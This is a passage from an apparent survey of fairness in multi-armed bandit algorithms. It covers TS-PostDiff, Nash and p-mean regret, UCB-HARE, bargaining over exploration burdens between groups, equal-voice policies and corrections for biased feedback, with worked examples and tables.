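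Little field data on TS-PostDiff exists. In 2021, Li, Nogas and colleagues ran ten experiments in real courses, with uniform assignment and TS-PostDiff side by side, and they describe two of them. In one, the threshold was 0.1 and the versions differed by only 0.016 among the 473 students assigned uniformly, and TS-PostDiff kept assigning students mostly at random. In the other, the threshold was 0.02 and the difference was 0.045 among 584 students, and TS-PostDiff favored the better version. The algorithm behaved as intended in both experiments, but two cases are too few to show how often it goes wrong. The researchers therefore resampled the 1,171 results of the second experiment 10,000 times. TS-PostDiff detected the difference in 46% of the simulated experiments, compared with 39% and 37% for the two simpler remedies.

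This rule is weakest when early failures make an arm look much worse than it is. The difference between the arms then no longer looks small, so coin flips become rare. Li, Nogas and colleagues point out that this gives the arm less chance to recover than a fixed share of coin flips would. In the example with A and B, a threshold of 0.1 leads to a coin flip about 17% of the time. B is selected about 10% of the time, compared with 2.4% under Thompson sampling and 50% under the overlap rule.

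The two rules also define a tie differently. Under the overlap rule, two arms are tied until the data can separate them, however far apart their means are. Under TS-PostDiff, they are tied if their means are probably within c of each other, even when the data clearly show which is better. With success rates of 0.52 and 0.50, FairBandits plays both arms equally for about 294,000 rounds and then always plays the better one. TS-PostDiff with c = 0.1 tends towards choosing between them with equal probability permanently, which loses an average of 0.01 per round. With rates of 0.6 and 0.2, FairBandits still needs about 405 rounds, while TS-PostDiff moves to the better arm much sooner. Unlike FairBandits, TS-PostDiff doesn't guarantee that, with probability 1 − δ, it never favors a worse or equal arm. It breaks the meritocratic rule as soon as a first result makes its beliefs about the arms unequal.

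A close relative of TS-PostDiff has a firmer theoretical basis. Pawel and Held (2025), in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization*, assign a starting probability to the hypothesis that the treatments are exactly equal. As data come in, Bayes' rule updates this probability. If it is currently q, a treatment in a two-arm trial has selection probability

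π = q/2 + (1 − q) × (the probability, if they differ, that this treatment is better)

In the example, a starting probability of 50% makes q about 36% and B's chance about 20%. Pawel and Held prove that, for normally distributed data, the selection probabilities of equal treatments converge to equal shares, whereas under Thompson sampling they stay random. Unlike TS-PostDiff, the method counts only exact equality as a tie, so in their simulations it moved towards the better treatment when the treatments differed. With a starting probability of 75%, it performed much like Thompson sampling with selection probabilities kept between 10% and 90%.

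They also reanalyzed a 1985 trial of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in critically ill newborns. The first baby got ECMO and survived, and the second got the standard treatment and died. An adaptive rule then assigned the next ten to ECMO, and all of them survived. After these 12 results, the probability that ECMO is better is 99% if the analysis gives no starting probability to the two treatments being equally good, and 86% if it gives that a starting probability of 50%. Later trials confirmed that ECMO works, but this one provided very little evidence about the standard treatment because only one baby received it.

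The protection can lapse with three or more arms, because the hypothesis is that *all* of them are equal. If two arms tie for best and a third is clearly worse, the data soon refute the hypothesis, and the method reverts to Thompson sampling for the two tied arms. The overlap rule would drop the third arm and keep treating the other two equally.

### The rules compared

The table shows how each rule divides the pulls between two arms with the given success rates. The last column gives B's chance of being pulled in the next round of the example, when B has 20 successes in 50 pulls and A has 30. The figures for FairBandits assume that estimates equal true means. The figures for the minimum share use Thompson sampling as the underlying algorithm.

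| Rule | Equal arms (0.5 and 0.5) | Nearly equal arms (0.52 and 0.50) | One clearly worse arm (0.6 and 0.2) | Chance of the unlucky arm B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Random split, possibly very uneven | Almost all to the better arm in the long run | Almost all to the better arm, soon | 2.4% |
| Overlap rule (FairBandits, δ = 0.05) | 50/50 | 50/50 until about round 294,000, then 100/0 | 50/50 until about round 405, then 100/0 | 50% |
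| Drawing a reward as well as a mean | Close to 50/50 | About 51/49 | About 70/30 | 40%, or 50% during exploration |
| Exposure in proportion to the mean (FairX-TS) | Close to 50/50 | About 51/49 | About 75/25 | 40% |
| Minimum share of 10% each | At least 10% each, the rest random | About 90/10 in the long run | About 90/10 | 2.4% |
| TS-PostDiff (c = 0.1) | Tends to 50/50 | Tends to 50/50 | Almost all to the better arm, soon | 10% |
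| Starting probability of 50% for exact equality | Tends to 50/50 | Almost all to the better arm in the long run | Almost all to the better arm, soon | 20% |

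## Who bears the cost of exploration among users

All the rules in the last table make an algorithm keep pulling arms that may be worse. This benefits the arms, but the users who arrive in those rounds bear any loss. Total regret doesn't show how unevenly that loss is spread. It may fall mostly on the first patients in a trial, or on one group of patients. If users want different arms, a rule that maximizes total reward can also leave the same minority with nothing in every round.

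### Averages that give more weight to badly served users

Barman, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, treat each of the T rounds as a different person. Write m₁, m₂ and so on for the expected rewards of the first person, the second person and so on, calculated before the run starts, and M for the mean of the best arm. Average regret is M minus the arithmetic mean of these T numbers. *Nash regret* uses the geometric mean instead:

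Nash regret = M − (m₁ × m₂ × … × m_T)^(1/T)

Nash regret is named after Nash social welfare, an economic measure that multiplies people's rewards together. In a product, only relative changes matter. Raising one patient's chance of recovery from 10% to 20% therefore makes up for lowering another's from 80% to 40%, although the first gains 10 percentage points and the second loses 40. Nash regret uses the geometric mean of rewards, which never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so Nash regret is at least as large as average regret.

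Both means belong to one family, the *p-mean*:

((m₁^p + m₂^p + … + m_T^p) / T)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p decreases toward −∞, the mean approaches the smallest of the T numbers, which is the expected reward of the worst-served person.

In an example with ten arms, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other nine always give 0. An algorithm chooses at random for 50 rounds, finds the best arm and plays it for the remaining 950. Each of the first 50 users has an expected reward of 0.1, and everyone after them gets 1. The arithmetic mean of these expected rewards is (50 × 0.1 + 950)/1,000 = 0.955. The geometric mean is 0.1^0.05, or 0.89, and the harmonic mean is 1,000/(50 × 10 + 950), or 0.69.

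The overlap rule makes the random phase longer. With δ = 0.05, and assuming each arm is pulled the same number of times, FairBandits plays these ten arms with equal probability for about 314 rounds before the best arm's interval separates from the others.

| Average of the 1,000 expected rewards | 50 random rounds | 314 random rounds (FairBandits) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.955 | 0.72 |
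| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| p = −2 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Worst-served user (p → −∞) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A mean of 0.955 allows 50 random rounds if it is arithmetic, 20 if it is geometric, and only 5 if it is harmonic. The equal chances that protect an arm with an unlucky start therefore do a lot of harm by any standard that puts weight on the first users.

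These measures use the reward each user could expect beforehand, not the reward the user actually gets. About 45 of the first 50 users get nothing, but each of them had a 10% chance of a reward of 1. If the algorithm tried the arms in a fixed order, starting with an arm that never gives a reward, the first user's expected reward would be 0, which would make the geometric mean for all 1,000 users 0 as well.

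### Why plain UCB fails, and a small repair

Barman and colleagues show that UCB has no meaningful guarantee for Nash regret. Their counterexample, as Sarkar and colleagues describe it, has two arms. One always succeeds, and the other succeeds with probability (2e)^(−T), which is practically zero. The rewards are then almost certain, so the rounds in which UCB tries the bad arm are almost entirely predictable. One such round multiplies the product of expected rewards by about (2e)^(−T), and the T-th root turns this into a factor of 1/(2e), or 0.18. A single badly served user among a million therefore lowers the geometric mean from 1 to 0.18, even though nearly everyone gets the best arm, because a product is extremely sensitive to its smallest factor.

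Barman and colleagues make two changes to UCB. Their algorithm first chooses at random for 16 × √(KT ln T / ln K) rounds. After that, it pulls the arm with the highest value of

average + 4 × √(average × ln T / n)

where n is the arm's number of pulls. The bonus shrinks along with the average, so an arm that has never paid anything gets no bonus at all, whereas UCB would keep returning to it. A refined version has Nash regret of order √(K ln T / T), which is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest possible average regret. The constant is large, though. With ten arms and a million rounds, the random phase takes about 124,000 rounds, and in runs of fewer than about 10,000 rounds it never ends.

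Sarkar and colleagues found in 2025 that the second change is unnecessary. Their algorithm, Welfarist-UCB, starts with blocks of K rounds and pulls every arm once per block, in a newly shuffled order. Each early user therefore has a 1/K chance of getting the best arm. This phase ends when some arm has a lower confidence bound L above zero and more than 192σ² ln T / L² pulls, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The algorithm then runs ordinary UCB. Its Nash regret is of order √(K ln T ln K / T), and the guarantee also covers unbounded rewards.

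Because the stopping rule depends on the data, the random phase is short when the best arm is good. Its length is proportional to 1/M², where M is the best arm's mean reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 we can take σ = 1/2. With ten arms and a million rounds, the phase then lasts about 9,600 rounds if the best arm always gives a reward of 1, but about 960,000 if it succeeds only 10% of the time. As runs got longer in simulations with 50 arms, the Nash regret of Welfarist-UCB fell faster than that of the algorithm by Barman and colleagues.

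An earlier method by Krishna and colleagues (2025) also combines random play with UCB, but its guarantee holds only if every arm's mean reward exceeds a minimum. By the formula that Sarkar and colleagues give, this minimum is above 1 for ten arms unless the run has more than about 160 billion rounds, so no ten arms with rewards between 0 and 1 could meet the condition in a shorter run.

### The price of strict fairness

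Negative values of p weigh badly served users more heavily than the geometric mean does. Write q for −p, so that q = 1 is the harmonic mean. The bound for Welfarist-UCB then grows as K^((q+1)/2)/√T, while the known lower bound was only √(K/T). Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, closed this gap. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee p-mean regret below the order of

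σ × √(K^max(1, q) / T)

and gave an algorithm that reaches this rate up to logarithmic factors. So up to the harmonic mean, fairness to early users doesn't raise the order of the regret at all. Beyond it, the cost rises steeply. With a hundred arms and q = 3, the new bound becomes informative after about a million rounds, ignoring constants, and the older one after about a hundred million.

The lower bound uses an instance in which one arm has mean μ and all the others have mean 0. The algorithm starts with no information about which arm is good, so the first user gets the good arm with probability 1/K. On average, a pull provides information at most proportional to the probability that it is of the good arm. Doubling this probability from 1/K to 2/K takes information of order 1/K, and each round provides at most order 1/K. The factors of 1/K cancel, so the doubling takes on the order of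 σ²/μ² rounds, however many arms there are. Each user in these rounds adds at least (K/2)^q to the sum inside the p-mean, which produces the factor K^q.

Uniform exploration does worse because it leaves the chance at 1/K until it has tested every arm, and that takes about K times as long. The new algorithm, UCB-HARE (for "Harmonic Anchored Rank Exploration"), tests some arms much sooner than others:

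1. It shuffles the arms into a random order.
2. It divides the run into pairs of rounds. A coin flip decides which round of a pair is for exploring and which is for safety.
3. The exploring rounds follow a fixed schedule in which the arm in position r gets 1/r as many pulls as the arm in first position.
4. In the safe round, the algorithm pulls the *anchor*, the arm with the highest lower confidence bound, provided that this bound is above zero. If no arm qualifies, it pulls the scheduled arm again.
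5. When an anchor exists and every arm has had enough pulls, the algorithm switches to ordinary UCB.

In the ten-arm example with 1,000 rounds, the arm whose reward is always 1 qualifies as the anchor after ten pulls. UCB-HARE reaches the tenth pull in round 18 if this arm is first in the shuffled order and in round 288 if it is last. Under uniform exploration, the tenth pull always comes between rounds 91 and 100. The chance that a user gets the best arm therefore starts to rise much earlier under UCB-HARE, although the algorithm may take longer to find that arm. Without the coin flip, the users in every second round would know in advance that they were the test subjects.

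In simulations, UCB-HARE beat algorithms that explore uniformly, and its advantage grew with q. However, its guarantee is meant for long runs. The first phase requires at least 146 pulls of each of the ten arms, so after 1,000 rounds the algorithm would still be exploring in half its rounds.

At the far end of the scale, where only the worst-served user counts, no algorithm can drive regret to zero. Nothing is known about the arms when the first user arrives, so if any of the ten could be the good one, that user's expected reward is at most 0.1 in the least favorable case. The regret is then at least 0.9, however long the run lasts.

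### When one group explores for another

Early users bear the burden of exploration because of when they arrive. A group can also bear it because experimenting on that group loses the least reward. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias study bandits in which a person from one of several groups arrives each round, and each group has its own set of available arms.

Their simplest case has two groups and three arms. Suppose that a new drug is available to both groups and cures 30% of patients, which nobody knows at the start. Group A also has an established drug known to cure 50%, and group B has one known to cure 60%. Giving the new drug to a patient lowers the expected reward by 0.2 in group A and by 0.3 in group B, so the total loss is smallest if only group A tests it.

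The lower bound of Lai and Robbins gives the approximate minimum number of tests needed over a long run. With a million patients, group A on its own would need about 168 tests to establish that the new drug is worse than its 50% drug. Group B alone would need about 75, because the new drug's 30% rate is easier to tell from 60% than from 50%. If the groups share their data, the 168 tests in group A are enough for both.

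| Expected regret over a million rounds | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 33.6 | 22.6 | 56.1 |
| Shared data, lowest total regret | 33.6 | 0 | 33.6 |
| Shared data, bargaining solution | 26.1 | 11.3 | 37.3 |

Sharing data eliminates group B's loss but does not reduce group A's. Baek and Farias proved more generally that if one group's best arm is worse than every other group's best arm, that group gains nothing from sharing under any algorithm with the lowest possible regret. The result concerns the part of the regret that grows with ln T, so a short run can deviate from it.

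KL-UCB, the UCB variant with tighter intervals, produces this outcome without using any information about fairness or groups. The new drug's upper bound rises very slowly while nobody takes the drug and drops each time someone does. Once the bound passes 0.5, the next patient from group A gets the new drug, and the bound falls again. It hardly ever climbs to 0.6, so patients from group B practically never get the drug, and group A, which has the worse alternatives, does almost all the testing.

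### Bargaining over the burden

Baek and Farias define a fair division using John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Each group's gain is its regret when learning alone minus its regret when learning together, and the fair division maximizes the product of these gains. Nash showed that this is the only solution that wastes no possible gain, treats parties in the same position equally, does not depend on the units of measurement, and does not change when unchosen options are removed.

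In the example, the product is largest when group B does about 38 of the 168 tests. Group A then saves 7.5 and group B saves 11.3, each half of the most that group could save without leaving the other worse off than it would be alone. Total regret is about a tenth higher than the lowest possible.

Baek and Farias give an algorithm, PF-UCB, that reaches this division in long runs. In each round, it uses the data so far to estimate what share of each arm's pulls each group should take on. It then finds the arms with the highest upper bound for at least one group. If the arriving group can use one of these arms and has taken less than its share of that arm's pulls, it gets that arm. Otherwise, it gets the arm with the best average.

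The *price of fairness* is the fraction of the total saving that bargaining gives up, one sixth in the example. When Baek and Farias gave groups access to arms at random, the median price was 7% with three groups and 1.5% with fifty. When one group could use every arm and each of the others only two, the median was 33% with three groups and 52% with fifty, and the price was above 92% in one case out of twenty.

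They also applied the idea to data on 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between people. The arms were three dose ranges. The table shows regret as a multiple of ln T for three racial groups, labeled A, B and C.

| Regret divided by ln T | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 |
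| Shared data, lowest total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 |
| Shared data, bargaining | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 |

When total regret is minimized, group C bears about 90% of it and gains little from sharing. The bargaining solution shifts part of group C's regret to group B and raises the total by only 1%. These figures come from solving the optimization problem with known parameters, not from running an algorithm. Baek and Farias have no proof that their method reaches the bargaining solution when patients have individual characteristics.

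The comparison changes if we count per patient. Group B makes up 9% of the patients and group C 59%. At the lowest total regret, a patient in group B bears about half as much of the loss as one in group C, but under bargaining about three times as much. Bargaining compares each group's loss with what it would lose if it learned alone. A small group learning alone would lose a great deal per person, so it is better off under bargaining even with a large burden. Someone who thinks every patient should run the same risk would reject this division.

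### Free riders, and a majority that does harm

In the drug example, group B is a free rider, since it benefits from tests that group A's patients undergo. Baek and Farias cite an earlier study of free riding by Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in which several decision-makers face the same bandit problem and each chooses its own arms. In several classes of problems, a decision-maker who can see the others' results can limit its total loss to a fixed amount, however long the run, whereas a lone learner's loss keeps growing with ln T. Those decision-makers choose to free-ride, but group B's patients do not, because the algorithm assigns the tests.

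Other people's data can also make a group worse off. Baek and Farias describe an example by Raghavan and colleagues (2018), illustrated here with made-up numbers. In a population of 10,000, the majority is 9,000 people who can use only arm 1. The minority is 900 people who can use only arm 2 and 100 who can use either. Arm 1 is better by 0.02.

Without the majority, arm 2 has far more data than arm 1, so UCB adds a larger bonus to arm 1, the better arm, and assigns it to the 100 flexible people. With the majority present, arm 1 has up to 9,000 pulls and arm 2 at most 1,000. The confidence half-widths at the end are 0.05 for arm 1 and 0.14 for arm 2. That difference is much larger than arm 1's advantage of 0.02, so UCB assigns the flexible people arm 2. Each of them loses 0.02 because the majority takes part.

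Baek and Farias object that the example depends on the length of the run. If the same arms stay in use, the half-widths keep shrinking, and with these proportions UCB would start to prefer arm 1 after about 280,000 people. From then on, the majority's data can only help, so they count the harm as negligible. But in a trial that ends after 10,000 patients, the harm is the entire effect, so the objection matters only for platforms that run for a very long time.

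### Users who want different arms

So far, each round has affected one person. *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah) studies decisions that affect everyone at once, such as a company policy or a conference's review process. Each pull gives every user a reward, but users may value the same arm differently, so there may be no arm that is best for everyone.

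In their example, four of ten users get a reward of 1 from arm 1 and nothing from arm 2, and the other six get the reverse. Adding up the rewards makes arm 2 the best, and an ordinary bandit algorithm would end up playing it every time. The four users would never get anything. Hossain and colleagues instead look for the probabilities that maximize the product of the users' expected rewards. If p is the probability of arm 1, the product is

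p⁴ × (1 − p)⁶

and it is largest at p = 0.4. Each side gets its arm in proportion to its numbers. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off user would give 50/50, regardless of how many people are on each side.

The algorithm has to learn every user's mean reward for every arm. Hossain and colleagues' version of UCB has regret of order N × K × √T or √N × K^(3/2) × √T, whichever is smaller. Here N is the number of users, and regret is the lost product summed over rounds. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) reports that Jones and colleagues (2023) improved this to order √(NKT) + NK.

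These bounds become informative only after very many rounds, because a product of many numbers below 1 is tiny. In the ten-user example, the best possible product is 0.0012, so even a useless algorithm has a regret of at most 0.0012 per round. Ignoring constants, the improved bound falls below this only after about 14 million rounds. Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead use the geometric mean, whose best possible value here is 0.51. Their regret bound grows much faster, as T^0.9 for ten users, but it becomes informative after about 1,700 rounds.

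Ahmed and Ghasemi study users who cannot put a number on a reward and can only say which of two options they prefer, such as dishes in a restaurant or music in a shared office. They assume that every user has one favourite that beats each other option more than half the time, and they measure an option's value to a user by how often it beats that favourite. To learn these values, the algorithm has to present each user's favourite, which may be worthless to everyone else. As a result, regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) × min(K, N)^(1/3) on some problems, while an algorithm that learns a single user's preferences can keep it to order ln T.

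### Equal voice

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that the product of rewards still measures only outcomes. They want every user to have the same influence on the decision. Under their rule, each of the N users controls 1/N of the total probability and puts it on their favourite arm, or divides it among tied favourites. An arm's selection probability is the sum of the shares placed on it. With four users favouring one arm and six favouring another, this again gives 40/60.

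The two approaches give different results when some users have stronger preferences than others. Suppose user 1 values the arms at 1 and 0.99, and user 2 values them at 0 and 1. The product of expected rewards is largest if the algorithm always plays arm 2, which gives the users 0.99 and 1 but means user 1 never gets their favourite arm. Equal voice requires playing each arm half the time, which gives them 0.995 and 0.5. Compared with always playing arm 2, user 1 gains 0.005 and user 2 loses 0.5.

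Caiata and colleagues accept this loss because they treat representation as a goal in its own right, though many people would take it as a reason to reject equal voice. They compare two children who share a car. One always gets their second-best seat, while the other alternates between the front seat and the worst one. The children may be equally satisfied on average, but only one of them ever sits in front. They also cite psychology research in which people resented a favorable court decision because the judge had not heard their side. The comparison is most convincing when users care about being able to choose, as in a vote on a public project. If the arms are drugs, a patient has little reason to want their best drug half the time rather than one that is almost as good every time.

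Caiata and colleagues proved that for some rewards, no policy can combine equal voice with the highest total reward, or with the most equal outcomes. This happens, for example, when one of three users gets 0.5 from arm 1 and nothing from arm 2, and the other two get 1 from arm 2 and nothing from arm 1.

| Goal | Probability of arm 1 | Expected reward of user 1 | Expected reward of users 2 and 3 |
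|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.67 each |
| Equal outcomes | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 each |
| Highest total reward | 0 | 0 | 1 each |

Equal voice guarantees every user at least 1/N of the highest reward they could get from any arm. It also prevents any group from using its combined share of the probability to give one member more influence without giving another less.

Caiata and colleagues simulated 7,776 cases with known rewards to see how often the goals conflict. They scored the best policy for each goal by all three standards, with 1 as the highest score.

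| Policy that maximizes | Equal voice | Equal outcomes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal voice | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Equal outcomes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Total reward | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Product of rewards | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Equal voice gave up little total reward in these cases, while the other policies often gave some users less than an equal say. Scores for equal outcomes are hard to interpret because the measure squares the gaps between users. A gap of 0.2 between every two users lowers the score by only 0.04, so nearly every policy scores well. In a further test with the preferences of 50 people over four options, equal voice reached 90% of the highest possible total reward, while the policy with the highest total scored only 0.38 for equal voice.

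Their learning algorithm also uses overlapping confidence intervals, but for a different purpose than FairBandits. For each user, it lists as possible favourites all arms whose upper bound reaches the lower bound of the arm that looks best for that user. It then chooses the arm probabilities that maximize the product, over all users, of the total probability on each user's list. In a slowly shrinking share of rounds, it picks arms purely at random so that every arm keeps getting data.

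The algorithm compares each arm only with the one that looks best for the user, so there is no chaining. Early on, every arm is on every user's list, so all policies score equally well and equal voice imposes no restriction. The algorithm is then free to play any arm, whereas FairBandits must give all arms the same chance when intervals are wide. This phase is long. In the test with 50 people, the top two arms differed by 0.27 for each person, and the intervals could separate them only after about 1,840 pulls of each arm.

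### Equal chances of receiving a treatment

In a trial that compares a treatment with no treatment, some users may care less about their group's losses than about their chance of being treated. Picard (2023), in *Does Personalized Allocation Make Our Experimental Designs More Fair?*, a preliminary draft, divides people's characteristics into two kinds. An experimenter may use some of them, X, to decide who gets the treatment, such as the severity of an illness. Others, G, are protected, such as gender or religion. Equal opportunity to receive the treatment then requires

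Pr(treated | X, G) = Pr(treated | X)

Two people with the same X must have the same chance of treatment whatever their G, but the two groups' average chances may differ if the groups differ in X. Picard therefore splits the gap between these averages into a part that X explains and a part that it doesn't, and counts only the second as unfair. Hardt and colleagues' condition differs in applying only to people for whom a positive decision would turn out to be right.

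A trial that gives everyone the same fixed chance of treatment satisfies equal opportunity, but a bandit algorithm that personalizes treatment may not. Suppose two groups have the same X, but the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 in one and lowers it by 0.1 in the other. Maximizing the benefit means treating only the first group, while equal opportunity requires giving both groups the same chance of treatment.

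Picard combines both goals in one formula, with a weight on each. With four equally common types of people, the best compromise in this case makes the two groups' chances of treatment differ by 4 × 0.1 × w, where w is the weight on benefit divided by the weight on equal opportunity. The chances differ by 0.4 if the weights are equal, and by 0.1 if equal opportunity counts four times as much. If the treatment helps both groups, even by different amounts, the conflict disappears. The model doesn't limit how many people can be treated, so giving everyone the highest possible chance satisfies both goals.

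An algorithm that leaves out G can still treat groups unfairly. If it ignores all characteristics, it looks for the treatment that is best on average, and Picard points out that it may then give everyone a treatment that harms a minority. Differences in arrival time can also make the groups' chances of treatment unequal. Suppose an algorithm treats 50% of patients in the first half of a trial and 90% in the second half, after learning that the treatment works. If 80% of one group arrive in the first half and 80% of the other in the second, the groups' average chances of treatment are 58% and 82%, even though the algorithm did not use group membership.

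## When the recorded reward is a poor measure of merit

The overlap rule lets an algorithm favor an arm only when the data show that its mean reward is higher. The confidence intervals narrow around the average of the recorded rewards, such as interview scores, reviews or clicks. If interviewers mark one group down or sellers buy good reviews, that average differs from merit. The fairness guarantee then applies to the ranking of arms by recorded reward, not by merit.

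### Narrow intervals around the wrong numbers

Suppose a marketplace chooses which of two sellers to show each customer. Seller A, from group 1, satisfies 60% of customers, and seller B, from group 2, satisfies 65%. The marketplace learns only whether the customer leaves a good review. A's reviews are accurate, but some customers mark down sellers from group 2, so only 50% of B's customers leave a good review.

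FairBandits with δ = 0.05 shows each seller with equal probability until their intervals stop overlapping, which happens near round 8,960 if the estimates equal the recorded means. A's interval then runs from 0.55 to 0.65 and B's from 0.45 to 0.55. From then on, A gets every customer, although it is the worse seller. Each interval contains the seller's average review, as the theorem guarantees, but B's interval excludes B's true value of 0.65.

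With accurate reviews, the algorithm would have needed about 40,700 rounds to establish that B is better. The bias reverses the gap between the sellers and doubles its size, so in less than a quarter of that time the algorithm wrongly concludes that B is worse.

No one can detect the error from the data alone, because a seller who really satisfied only 50% of customers would produce the same records. Tighter confidence intervals only lead the algorithm to the wrong conclusion sooner. Joseph and colleagues use separate weights for each group, but this doesn't help either, because the algorithm learns the bias as if it were part of the group's quality. Any correction therefore needs an assumption from outside the data.

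### Estimating a group's bias

Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, assume that the groups' average true rewards are equal. Their example is a lender who sees a borrower's down payment at once but learns about repayment only years later. The down payment is a biased signal for one sex, and repayment is what the lender cares about. For an arm in the affected group, the model is

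recorded reward = β·x + ψ·x + noise

Here x is the list of features, β holds the arm's true weights, and ψ holds bias weights that all arms in the group share. For the other group, ψ is zero. The bias depends on the features, so it can be larger for some applicants than for others, and the estimate of ψ shows which features contribute to it. Regret depends only on the true part, β·x.

Their algorithm, GroupFairTopInterval, is a variant of UCB. In round t it works as follows:

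1. With probability 1/t^(1/3), it pulls a random arm, as Interval Chaining does.
2. Otherwise, it fits one set of weights to each arm's past rewards and another to the pooled rewards of each group.
3. For each arm in the affected group, it takes the arm's predicted reward, subtracts the prediction from its own group's weights, and adds the prediction from the other group's weights.
4. It adds the half-widths of all the estimates involved and pulls the arm with the highest total.

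Suppose the marketplace has many sellers in each group, and the average seller in either group satisfies 60% of customers. The recorded averages are 0.60 for group 1 and 0.45 for group 2. Seller B's corrected score is 0.50 − 0.45 + 0.60 = 0.65, which is its true rate. But if group 2's reviews were accurate and its sellers averaged 0.45, the same correction would rank a seller with a true rate of 0.50 above seller A, and the marketplace would lose 0.10 per round. The algorithm can also work with a known difference between the groups' averages, but Schumann and colleagues warn that choosing this difference raises many other ethical questions.

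The group averages are also flawed because they come from the arms that the algorithm pulls, and a UCB algorithm mostly pulls the best ones. If the pulls concentrate on one arm in each group, each group's weights approach those of its leading arm, and the correction moves the two leading arms towards a tie even if one is truly better.

Schumann and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithms and a term that grows more slowly, the true regret is at most of order

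√(dn/l) × T^(2/3)

for n arms and d features, where l is larger the more varied the features are. The random pulls alone take up about 150 of the first 1,000 rounds and 15,000 of the first million. With more than two groups, the user also has to supply the average reward that all groups are supposed to share. The theorem limits regret only. GroupFairTopInterval holds no lottery while intervals overlap, so an individual arm can still lose out to a worse one about which the algorithm knows less.

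In the main simulation, five of ten arms belonged to the affected group, the bias weights averaged 10, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. After early exploration, GroupFairTopInterval gave the affected group about half of the pulls. Its true regret was similar to ordinary UCB's regret measured by the biased rewards. When the bias was large, both ordinary UCB and Interval Chaining pulled the affected arms less often and had high true regret. As the number of arms grew, Interval Chaining divided its pulls more evenly between the groups, but only because longer chains made its choices nearly random, and its regret rose steeply.

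A simpler remedy is to pick a group at random and run UCB within it. This gives the groups equal shares by construction, but it did badly in the simulations. Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, an earlier version of the paper, that the best applicant may be in the other group every time, so regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. It also grows this way if, for example, two men and two women apply in each round, with qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The best of four applicants has an average quality of 0.80 and the best of two only 0.67, so even a lender who knew every applicant's quality would lose an average of 0.13 per round by drawing the group first.

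Schumann and colleagues also tested the algorithm on two sets of real records. The first covers household incomes in the Philippines. Households headed by women often earn more there, so the researchers treated households headed by men as the affected group. They used ten arms, one for each combination of sex and five age bands. The second contains scores from COMPAS, a tool that rates the risk that defendants in the United States will reoffend. Its six arms combined three age bands with whether the person was African-American. In both tests, the affected group's share of pulls approached one half, and recorded regret rose only a little.

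Nobody knows the unbiased rewards in these data, so the tests show that the algorithm evens out the pulls but not that it finds the better arms. The income data also fit the model poorly. Schumann and colleagues attribute the income gap to the many Filipino women who work abroad, which would make it a real difference rather than a measurement error.

### Ranking people within their own group

Sometimes rewards from different groups measure different things. A university that hires researchers from several disciplines can't compare their citation counts directly, because some fields cite far more than others. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares each candidate only with their own group. A candidate's *relative rank* is the share of the group whose expected reward is no higher than theirs. A policy is group meritocratic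 fair if it always selects a candidate with the highest relative rank.

Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 in group 1 and between 0.5 and 1 in group 2. A candidate from group 1 with a reward of 0.45 has a rank of 0.9. A candidate from group 2 with a reward of 0.80 has a rank of 0.6, so the candidate from group 1 gets the job. Joseph and colleagues' rule would forbid this choice, since every member of group 2 has a higher expected reward than anyone in group 1.

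Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, so with one candidate from each group, each group is hired equally often. The average recorded reward in the example is 0.58, compared with 0.75 if the employer always hired from group 2. The employer loses nothing if the gap comes only from how the two fields count citations, but loses 0.17 in every round if group 2 really is better at the job. Again, the employer can't tell from the records which is true. Using ranks also assumes that people in the same position in their groups are equally deserving, which is a stronger assumption than equal averages.

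The algorithm, Fair-Greedy, has to learn both the formula for rewards and the distribution of rewards in each group. It splits the past rounds into two halves. It estimates the formula's weights by ridge regression on the rewards from the earlier half, then uses them to predict the reward of every candidate in the later half, including those it did not select, since it observed their features too. It uses these predictions to estimate each current candidate's rank within their group, and picks the candidate with the highest estimated rank.

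Fair-Greedy needs no confidence intervals or random phase. Unlike an ordinary greedy algorithm, it doesn't get stuck, because the top-ranked candidate regularly comes from each group and the algorithm keeps collecting data on all of them.

Grazzi and colleagues measure fairness by the gap in rank between the best-ranked candidate and the one selected, summed over all T rounds. With K groups and d features, this sum is at most of order K³ + √(dT), ignoring logarithms. The proof assumes that rewards vary continuously and that candidates from different groups are independent. The second assumption would fail if, for example, some job advertisements attracted strong candidates from every group at once. Small groups also slow learning when candidates arrive from a mixed population. One term of the bound grows about 32-fold if the rarest group appears a tenth as often as it would if all groups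 were equally common.

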